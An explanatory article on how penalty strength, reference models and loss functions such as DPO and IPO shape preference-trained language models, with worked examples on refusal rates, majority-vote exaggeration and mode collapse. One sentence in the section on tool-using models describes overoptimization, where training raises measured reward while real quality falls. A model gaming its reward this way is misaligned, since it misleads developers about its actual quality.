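# Regularization in preference optimization: how penalties, reference models and loss functions decide how far a model moves

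## What is preference optimization, and where does the reference model enter?

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. The training objective usually also includes a regularizer, which penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The judgements determine the direction in which the model changes, and the regularizer limits how far it moves. AI developers use these methods to make chatbots more helpful and to train them to refuse certain requests. Depending on how the developer sets up the regularizer, training on the same judgements can make a model refuse a dangerous request slightly more often than before, or almost every time.

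### From raw text to comparisons

The process starts with pretraining, which adjusts a network's parameters on a very large body of text until the network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) well. A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned one such model, OpenAI's GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT.

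InstructGPT's training began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, higher for responses that people tend to prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

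One reason to ask people for comparisons rather than grades is that they struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. A language model can also do the comparing. DPO is a method that does without the separate reward model, and in most of its modern uses a strong language model labels the preferences, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on these training methods.

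### Preferences as probabilities

Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request only by refusing or complying. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer the refusal, the preference probability, p, is 0.73. A real model can word a refusal in many ways and can comply partially, to varying degrees, but two responses are enough to follow the mathematics.

Disagreement of this kind is ordinary. The labelers whom Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with each other about 73% of the time. (That figure is not itself a value of p. Two annotators picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so if every pair were equally contested, 73% agreement would correspond to a p of about 0.84.)

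To get from these shares to a reward, nearly all of the methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons in the 1950s. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the difference between two scores fixes the share of people who prefer one to the other:

p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives an even split, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Equivalently, the reward difference is the log-odds of the preference, log(p / (1 − p)), so in the running example the refusal has a reward 1 higher than compliance. Because p depends only on the difference, adding the same constant to both rewards leaves it unchanged.

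The Bradley-Terry assumption restricts which preferences can be represented. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state the exact condition: for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero. Cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, violate this condition, but so do some preferences with a consistent ranking. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry requires that 88% prefer A to C. If only 75% do, no set of scores can reproduce these preferences. A bigger network does not help, because each response still gets a single score. The problem cannot arise with only two responses, as in the refusal example.

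### The objective and its penalty

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, π, that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response y to a prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is a copy of an earlier model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. It stays frozen during preference optimization and serves only as a point of comparison.

The standard measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

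KL(π, π_ref) = average over responses y from π of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

In practice, one estimates the divergence by generating responses from the policy, computing the log-probability of each under both models, and averaging the difference. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the models changes its value, so it is not a true distance. Because the average runs over the policy's own responses, the penalty falls on text that the policy produces but the reference rarely would, and responses the policy has stopped giving contribute almost nothing.

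With these pieces, the objective for a given prompt is:

maximize: average reward of the policy's responses − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The coefficient β is the penalty strength. Wills and colleagues write it as τ, and *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses λ.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for including the KL penalty. It preserves some randomness in the output. It also keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are still valid, since the reward model was trained only on samples from the original model. Finally, in the experiments on writing style, the penalty was part of the definition of the task. Labelers judged whether a continuation was, for example, positive and happy, and the researchers relied on closeness to the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic. Much of what they wanted from the policy therefore came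 from the reference model rather than the preference data.

For summarization, they fixed β at 0.1 on one dataset and 0.03 on another. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for the style tasks they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. At 10 nats, a typical response was about 22,000 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference, though this averages only roughly 0.4 nats per token over a 24-token continuation.

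The KL penalty remains the most popular regularizer in RLHF, and most implementations use it as of 2026, according to the online RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is becoming less common in training models that use tools over many steps. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists recent recipes for such models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that have no KL penalty toward a reference. In one recipe that Lambert worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on no penalty (β = 0). Lambert links the wider shift to rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. These rewards are much less prone to overoptimization, where further training raises the measured reward while real quality falls. The penalty still matters for judgements of whether a refusal was appropriate, which a program can't check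 in this way.

### What the best policy looks like

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Writing out the KL divergence puts everything under one average over the policy's responses:

average of [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β × average of log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

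This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The one obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum fixes that. Call the sum Z(x), and call the resulting distribution q. The objective becomes:

−β × KL(π, q) + β log Z(x)

The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals q. Hence the optimal policy is:

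π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does the best policy, however high the reward.

The formula is easier to use as a statement about odds. Dividing the probability of one response by that of another removes Z(x):

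new odds = reference odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Now suppose the reference model refuses the dangerous request 60% of the time. Its odds of refusing are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The reward difference is 1, so the new odds are 1.5 × exp(1/β).

| β | Factor on the odds | Odds of refusing | Refusal rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.66 | 62% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.08 | 80% | 0.09 |
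| 0.1 | 22,026 | 33,040 | 99.997% | 0.51 |

The annotators and the reference model are the same in every row. We can check the middle row against the objective by giving refusal a reward of 1 and compliance a reward of 0, with β = 1. A policy identical to the reference has no penalty and scores 0.6. A policy that always refuses gets a reward of 1 but has a KL penalty of 0.51, so its net score is 0.49, which is worse than not training at all. The 80% policy scores 0.71, and no other policy beats it.

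A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because doubling both β and every reward gives exactly the same policy. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have variance 1, while the rewards in the table are in log-odds of annotator preference, so their β of 0.1 is not directly comparable to the 0.1 in the table.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Reinforcement learning is one way to approach this optimum, but it requires a trained reward model and repeated sampling from the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

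r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Every policy is thus optimal for some reward, and we can recover that reward from the policy, apart from the term with Z(x). That term looks like a serious problem because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give, which nobody can compute for a real language model.

But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Let y_w be the response that the annotator preferred and y_l the one that the annotator rejected. Both answer the same prompt, and Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so the same β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and the subtraction removes it:

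r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β × { log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] }

The quantity in braces is the margin, h. Rearranged, it is the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one under the policy, minus the same log-odds under the reference. It records how much training has raised those log-odds. Putting βh into the Bradley-Terry formula gives σ(βh) as the policy's implied probability that an annotator prefers y_w. DPO then does what one does with any probabilistic classifier, and minimizes the negative log of the probability it gives to the labels that annotators actually chose:

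DPO loss for one comparison = −log σ(βh)

Computing the loss for each comparison takes four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under each of the two models. The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference, so at first h is 0 and the loss is log 2 for every pair. Gradient steps then raise the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. These steps give more weight to comparisons that the implied reward currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

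DPO's loss has no KL term. The reference model appears only in h, and β appears only as the factor multiplying h. The penalty still has an effect when labels are mixed, as the running example shows. When 73% of annotators prefer refusal, some comparisons push h up and others push it down, and the average loss is lowest where σ(βh) equals 0.73. That requires βh = 1, so h = 1/β, and the odds of refusing rise by a factor of exp(1/β), as in the table. If every annotator prefers refusal, p is 1, its log-odds are infinite, and no finite margin minimizes the loss.

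Wills and colleagues point out that a policy with a positive margin favours the preferred response more than the reference did, but may still favour the alternative. For example, when refusing a dangerous request is the preferred response, a margin of 1 raises a refusal rate of 60% to 80%, and one of 10% to 23%. In the second case, the model still complies with most dangerous requests, even though DPO's implied classifier now gets the comparison right.

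The derivation shows that DPO and KL-penalized reinforcement learning have the same optimum if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, but real training runs may not reach it, so the two methods can produce different models. Rafailov and colleagues compared methods by training models to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the known true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods, DPO got more reward for a given KL divergence than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Those models had at most 6 billion parameters, and later experience with DPO has been less favorable. Lambert describes DPO as having a slightly lower ceiling than methods that sample from the policy as it trains, but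 notes that Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, still used it in part of their training.

In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tried penalty strengths (β) from 0.05 to 5. For a reward difference of 1, a β of 5 multiplies the odds by 1.22, while a β of 0.05 multiplies them by about 485 million. They say they did not meaningfully tune β for the summarization task.

### Three settings

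How far the policy moves from the reference therefore depends on three choices that a developer makes before training starts. The penalty strength, β, sets how much a given level of agreement among annotators changes the model's odds. The loss function sets the target margin. In DPO, the target is the annotators' log-odds divided by β. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes the target in IPO, a later alternative, as a constant margin over the reference. The reference model supplies the starting odds, including the example's 60% refusal rate, which no annotator voted for.

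## What does the strength of the penalty decide when people disagree?

Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits one hypothesis than the other. The formula for the best policy likewise multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by exp(reward difference / β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the trained policy as an approximation of the posterior. On this reading, training with a KL penalty is a case of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the nearest distribution within a manageable family, here the distributions that the network can represent.

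Korbak and colleagues came to this reading through a problem with training on reward alone. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, even if the reward is perfect and the search exhaustive. With a penalty, the target is a whole distribution, the reference reweighted by the evidence. They think the main benefit of this view is that it separates two kinds of failure that both matter when annotators disagree: choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the chosen one.

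### Counting the vote more than once

Under Bradley-Terry, the reward difference is the annotators' log-odds, so the formula for the best policy becomes:

new odds = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators think an assistant should add a health warning to a fasting plan, and 40 prefer the plan without one. The odds in favor of the warning are then 1.5. With penalty strength β, training multiplies the reference model's odds of including the warning by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, it multiplies them by 1.5 once. At β = 0.1, it does so ten times, as if ten separate groups of annotators had each split 60 to 40.

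| β | Times the vote counts | Warning rate, from a reference at 50% | Warning rate, from a reference at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 99.97% | 97% |

If the reference model gives both responses equally often, a β of 1 makes the trained model match the annotators' split exactly, while a β of 0.1 makes it give the majority's choice almost every time, even when the majority is modest. If the reference gives the warning only 1% of the time, a β of 1 leaves the warning almost as rare, even though most annotators preferred it. The two responses become equally likely at a β of about 0.088, and the model favors the majority's choice only below that value.

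No single β matches the annotators' 60% vote in both columns. A β of about 0.081 would move the model from the 1% reference to 60%, but from the even reference to 99%. A training run normally applies one β to every prompt, but the reference is lopsided on only some of them.

Very close votes are sensitive to β too. At β = 0.01, if the reference model is evenly split between two answers, a 51–49 vote moves the trained model to 98% for the majority's choice. If the vote is exactly even, β makes no difference, because the vote's odds are 1 and 1 raised to any power is 1. The trained model then keeps the reference model's odds.

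*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reaches the same formula and notes that a β of 0.1 or 0.01 raises the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. It concludes that RLHF "vastly overrepresents the majority preference." It also notes that β sets both the relative weight of the reference model and the sharpness of the result. A developer who lowers β to reduce the reference model's influence therefore also exaggerates the majority preference.

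The analogy with Bayes' rule is imperfect. As evidence of which response most people prefer, 6,000 votes out of 10,000 would be far stronger than 6 out of 10, but the formula treats the two samples identically because both give odds of 1.5. The value 1/β plays the part of sample size, and the developer sets it without looking at how many people voted.

### Why KL training does not reproduce the vote

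A natural benchmark is a model that gives answers in proportion to people's votes, though opinions differ on whether a model should do this. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call a policy "preference matching" if it gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's reward. With only two responses, that probability is the vote share. They prove that training with a KL penalty does not generally produce such a policy, even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

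In the table above, the policy matches the vote when β is 1 and the reference model gives the responses equal probability, but no real language model gives equal probability to all its possible responses. Other researchers had blamed the reward model for skewed results, either because a single score cannot represent a divided population or because the reward model had overfitted a small dataset. If Xiao and colleagues are right, fixing the reward model would still leave a bias. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family, the f-divergences, does not remove it either, because the reference model's probability still multiplies the result. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the target distribution stays biased.

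In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the model almost entirely disregards a minority's preference. This can happen when the reference model gives one response nearly all the probability, because the trained model then does the same, at least at β = 1. It can also happen when β is small. For example, a β of 0.1 can turn a majority of 70% into more than 99%.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether references are this lopsided in practice by sampling two responses to each prompt from the open model Llama-2-7B. The reference usually gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect that length is part of the cause, since each added token lowers a text's probability.

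That explanation also weakens the evidence, because a model could recommend coffee and tea equally often and still give one short sentence about coffee a thousand times the probability of one long sentence about tea. A large difference in probability between two particular texts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model favors one opinion. Xiao and colleagues also cite earlier survey research in which language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. This is more direct evidence that minority views go missing, but it does not show that the KL penalty causes this.

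Their remedy starts from the question of which regularizer would reproduce the vote. Let R(π) be a bonus added to a response's reward, where π is the policy's probability for that response. At the optimum, a small increase in the probability of any response must bring the same gain, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) is the same constant for every response. A matching policy has π proportional to exp(r), which means that r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this in gives:

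R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating and dividing by π leaves:

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant affects which policy is best. The average of −log π over the policy's responses is its entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. To match the vote, we therefore maximize reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference model. This is equivalent to using a KL penalty with β = 1 toward a reference that gives every possible response the same probability.

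"Every possible response" includes gibberish, because almost all sequences of tokens are meaningless. A reward model may score these sequences inaccurately because it learned from ordinary text. When Xiao and colleagues tried the plain version on OPT-1.3B, a smaller open model, the model's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token, so natural text has a low value. One sample from Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" over and over.

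They therefore brought the reference model back as a filter. Their conditional version rewards entropy only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, α, and applies the usual KL penalty below it. They then measured the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences over pairs of responses and the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the divergence was 2.23 with ordinary KL training and 1.57 with the conditional version at α = 0.3, a reduction of 29%. For OPT-1.3B, the largest reduction was from 1.16 to 0.68, at β = 0.1.

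The improvement is real on their measure, but 1.57 is still far from zero, and the comparison is with a reward model's preferences rather than people's. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which one would not expect from an entropy bonus, while the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the filter concentrates the model on responses above the threshold. The experiment shows that a different regularizer can bring a model closer to the reward model's vote shares, but it does not show that the text becomes more varied.

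### Should a model answer in proportion to the vote?

If 10% of annotators mistakenly prefer a wrong answer to an arithmetic question, a model that matches the split in their preferences will give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. Someone must then sort the prompts, which is hardest when people disagree about whether a correct answer exists.

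If 73% of annotators prefer that a model refuse a dangerous request, a model that matches the vote complies 27% of the time. Someone who samples ten responses then has a 96% chance of getting at least one that complies. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to refuse or comply, the compliance rate would fall to about 1 in 21,000. This sharpening is desirable for dangerous requests, but a training run with a single β also applies it to the fasting question, where it suppresses the plain plan that 40% wanted.

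Matching also may not help people in the minority much. A user usually sees one response, so under a matching policy 60% of users see the plan with a warning and 40% see it without one, regardless of which they would have preferred. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. In their example, a user asks whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model could describe the range of views people hold (Overton pluralism), answer from a perspective the user specifies (steerable pluralism), or give each position as often as the population does (distributional pluralism). Vote matching is a form of distributional pluralism. A response that sets out both sides might serve a divided public better, but a comparison dataset can reward it only if somebody writes it and annotators prefer it.

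Even where a model should reproduce the proportions of people's preferences, someone has to decide whose preferences count. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical population of two equal groups, where one favours option A by 80% to 20% and the other favours B by the same margin. A model that answers each group with the other's preferences still matches the overall 50–50 split. The annotators may also not resemble the public. Korbak and colleagues note that most RLHF studies at the time recruited crowdworkers either from the United States alone or from the United States and Southeast Asia.

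Vote shares are thus more useful as a baseline than as a general target. Researchers can use them to measure how far training has exaggerated or suppressed a preference without assuming that every preference deserves its share of the output.

### The same arithmetic outside opinion

Researchers who train models on mathematics and molecule design have seen a similar loss of variety, which they call mode collapse, where the model concentrates on one or a few of many good answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common symptom. After reinforcement learning on problems a program can check, models often do better on a single attempt but worse when they get many attempts and need only one to succeed.

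GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective often has no diverse solution, so even unlimited computing power and perfect optimization would not produce one. Many proposed cures are based on the assumption that a diverse solution exists and training fails to find it. The paper uses the same odds formula, with an arbitrary reward in place of the vote. With β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of just 0.1 makes one response more than 10^43 times as probable as another that was equally probable under the reference model.

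Ties cause a different problem, because changing β doesn't affect the odds between two answers with the same reward. If a program awards 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest, any two correct answers keep the odds the reference model gave them, so an unusual correct solution stays rare relative to the common ones. The same happens when a vote splits evenly.

If two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, they become equally likely at one value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two good answers, where one had a reward of 0.75 and the other had a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. According to the formula, the favoured answer should switch at a β of about 0.132, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. Their fix, called MARA, raises the rewards of good but unusual answers just enough to offset their lower reference probability.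 It improved both quality and diversity in their experiments on language models and chemical models.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which appears to contradict them. The proof shows that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the best policy. Both results follow from the same formula, but they differ in what counts as collapse. In the fasting example with an even reference and a β of 0.01, the best policy omits the warning about once in 4 × 10^17 responses, which is enough to satisfy the proof even though no user will ever see such a response.

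Real networks may collapse further than the formula implies. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal policy as β approaches zero is the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the right ones kept in their original proportions. A network usually cannot represent that distribution exactly, so training produces a different one. In a toy example with three correct answers, one candidate policy is right 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original proportions, while another is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to one answer. When β is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the training objective.

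Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the collapse to maximizing average reward itself. Each answer contributes its reward times its current probability to the average, so a slightly more probable answer gets larger updates and becomes more probable still, even when the rewards are equal. Sinha and colleagues cancel this effect by dividing each reward by the answer's probability, after which answers settle at probabilities proportional to their rewards. Their proof that collapse is inevitable assumes no KL penalty. With one, the best policy keeps equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as the reference model does, though the feedback they describe could still distort a run that stops before reaching that policy.

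Researchers agree less on the remedy. Li and colleagues argue that the choice of divergence is a neglected way to preserve diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not prevent collapse by itself, and that the penalty strength and the scale of the rewards matter more. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the usual divergence but reshapes the reference distribution, which improves results on mathematical problems for both single and repeated attempts. *MaD-RL* (2026) is the most direct option for a developer who wants a 60–40 split, because the developer specifies the target distribution and training compares it with a count of the model's sampled answers.

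### Is β only a tuning knob?

One can object that this account gives β too much meaning. Engineers adjust β until the model works well, and its value depends on other arbitrary choices.

The scale of the rewards is one such choice. A β of 0.1 counts the vote ten times only if reward differences equal the annotators' log-odds. A reward model that has overfitted may exaggerate those differences, and a larger β would then correct for it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that β may calibrate an imperfect reward model, in which case the bias it introduces would be relatively minor.

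Because the reward scale is arbitrary, β alone does not show how heavily the vote counts, but one can still calculate the weight by dividing the reward difference by β and then by the annotators' log-odds. Suppose a reward model assigns a difference of 0.81 to a 60–40 pair, whose true log-odds are 0.405. With β at 0.2, training aims to count that vote ten times. A developer could set a maximum KL divergence instead of β, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the two formulations are equivalent, so the limit also implies a weight on the vote.

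*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that DPO's β is the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the annotators' noise, which is roughly how large a reward difference has to be before annotators reliably notice it. Measuring rewards in different units changes both by the same factor, so β stays the same. At DPO's optimum, the annotators' vote is therefore weighted by 1/β whatever the units.

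Kruzhilov's main result gives the objection better support, because it concerns whether training reaches that optimum. In DPO, β also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller β means smaller steps. Suppose that training effectively stops once the gradient with respect to the margin falls below some tolerance τ. The margin at that point is:

h = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start and the model hardly moves. As β increases, the final margin rises to a peak at about 4.6τ and then declines. Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence was 0.83 nats per token at a β of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, which fits the usual view that a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. But at the smallest values of β, the model also stayed close to the reference. A developer who lowers β to give annotators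 more influence can therefore reduce their influence.

The training loss does not reveal the problem because it depends only on the product βh. Two runs can have nearly identical loss curves while their divergences from the reference differ several-fold. Retuning the learning rate can partly compensate, and optimizers that adapt step sizes often hide the effect, though it reappears at very small β. When training stops also matters in reinforcement learning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit KL penalty gave no higher true reward than stopping training at a given divergence.

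The learning rate and the stopping point, as well as β, affect how far a majority's preference displaces the reference model's behavior. Developers usually choose these for engineering reasons too. The trained model still gives the majority's preference some weight, but these additional settings make that weight harder to predict.

Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading offers limited guidance on choices such as which β to use. Developers often train with several values and keep the one that scores best. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, did this for two open models with 7 billion parameters. They trained on 64,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored, and evaluated the resulting models on AlpacaEval2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with its own answers. The last column below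 gives the share of held-out pairs in which Mistral-7B assigned the better response a higher probability than the worse one.

| β | Mistral-7B score | Tulu-2-7B score | Mistral-7B pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text | 70.4% |

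Earlier projects had trained both models with a β of 0.1. Liu and colleagues found that 0.01 was best for Mistral-7B and 0.02 for Tulu-2-7B, and that slightly lower values seriously hurt performance. The last column keeps rising after the score starts to fall. At a β of 0.005, the model follows the training preferences most closely, but GPT-4 rates its answers lower than those of every other model except the untrained one. Liu and colleagues also found that a small β produces extreme changes in the probabilities of certain tokens, which probably makes the model unstable.

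Choosing β by AlpacaEval2 score is sensible for a model that follows instructions, but it is a poor way to decide how much a minority's opinion should count, because the benchmark does not measure that. The training data also had only one label per pair, based on GPT-4's scores, so it did not record how people would have split. If people split 51–49 between two responses and the reference model gives both equal probability, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the optimal policy's probability of giving the majority's response from 60% to 98%. In this sweep, the reason to make that change for Mistral-7B was a 2.2-point gain on AlpacaEval2.

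## Why does DPO's penalty lose its force when everyone agrees?

In DPO, β limits how far the model moves only if annotators disagree. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that if everyone prefers the same response, the optimal policy never gives the other one, whatever the value of β. With two possible responses and unlimited training, setting β to 0.1 leads to the same behavior as setting it to 1,000.

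### An infinite target

If a share p of annotators prefers that a model refuse a dangerous request, DPO's target margin is their log-odds divided by β:

h = log(p / (1 − p)) / β

At that margin, the gradients from the two groups' labels cancel. DPO has no separate KL term, so only the dissenting labels stop the margin from growing, and β determines how large it gets before they do. If p is 1, there are no dissenting labels. The slope of the loss is then −βσ(−βh), which is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. At the optimum, the probability of complying is zero.

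The table shows the optimum for a reference model that refuses 60% of the time.

| Annotators who prefer refusal | Best margin, β = 1 | Refusal rate, β = 1 | Best margin, β = 10 | Refusal rate, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 80% | 0.10 | 62% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 93% | 0.22 | 65% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.46 | 70% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.69 | 75% |
| 100% | Infinite | 100% | Infinite | 100% |

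At β = 10, the model stays fairly close to the reference in every row except the last. Even one dissenting annotator in a million would hold the best refusal rate to 86%, but with no dissent it is 100%.

In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same problem. Under Bradley-Terry, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward difference, which stays infinite when divided by any β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace this to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising a response's support from 50% to 73% adds 1 to its log-odds, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Their alternative loss, IPO, replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself, which keeps the target finite.

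For a dangerous request, a developer may well want a refusal rate of 100%. But labels can be unanimous when people are not.

### Unanimity in small samples

The p in the training loss is the share of collected labels that favor one response, and those labels may come from very few people. If the true share is q and n annotators label a pair independently, they all agree with probability qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ.

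| Labels per pair | All agree if p = 0.6 | All agree if p = 0.8 | All agree if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 52% | 86% |
| 5 | 9% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 11% | 60% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use an example in which the true probability p that a person prefers one response to the other is 0.8. Three annotators would all agree on about half of such pairs, and DPO's optimum would then give zero probability to a response that a fifth of people prefer.

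When a dataset has only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. The binarized version of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, is an example. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt, after which the highest-scoring one became the preferred response and one of the other three became the rejected response. The label is the same whether the two scores were nearly equal or far apart.

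A single label can also go against the majority. In the fasting example, 60% of people want the health warning, so a lone annotator chooses the plan without it 40% of the time. If that happens, the optimum for that pair is a model that never gives the warning, however large β is. Three annotators would all choose the plan without the warning about 6% of the time.

In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) makes the same argument and concludes that matching an infinite margin makes the model overconfident in the winning response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also worry about the losing response. When there are many possible responses and little data, some responses appear in only one or two comparisons and never win. DPO's optimum gives such a response zero probability, even though one or two losses are weak evidence against it.

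### An experiment with three responses

To check that actual training behaves this way, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used a toy problem with no prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contained one comparison for each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. The policy was three adjustable numbers, which a softmax function converted into probabilities.

They trained this policy for 18,000 steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size, and drew nine comparisons at random for each step. They tried several penalty strengths and repeated each setting with 10 random seeds. At every penalty strength, DPO converged to a policy that always gives A, and the results varied so little between seeds that the confidence intervals are hard to see on their plots.

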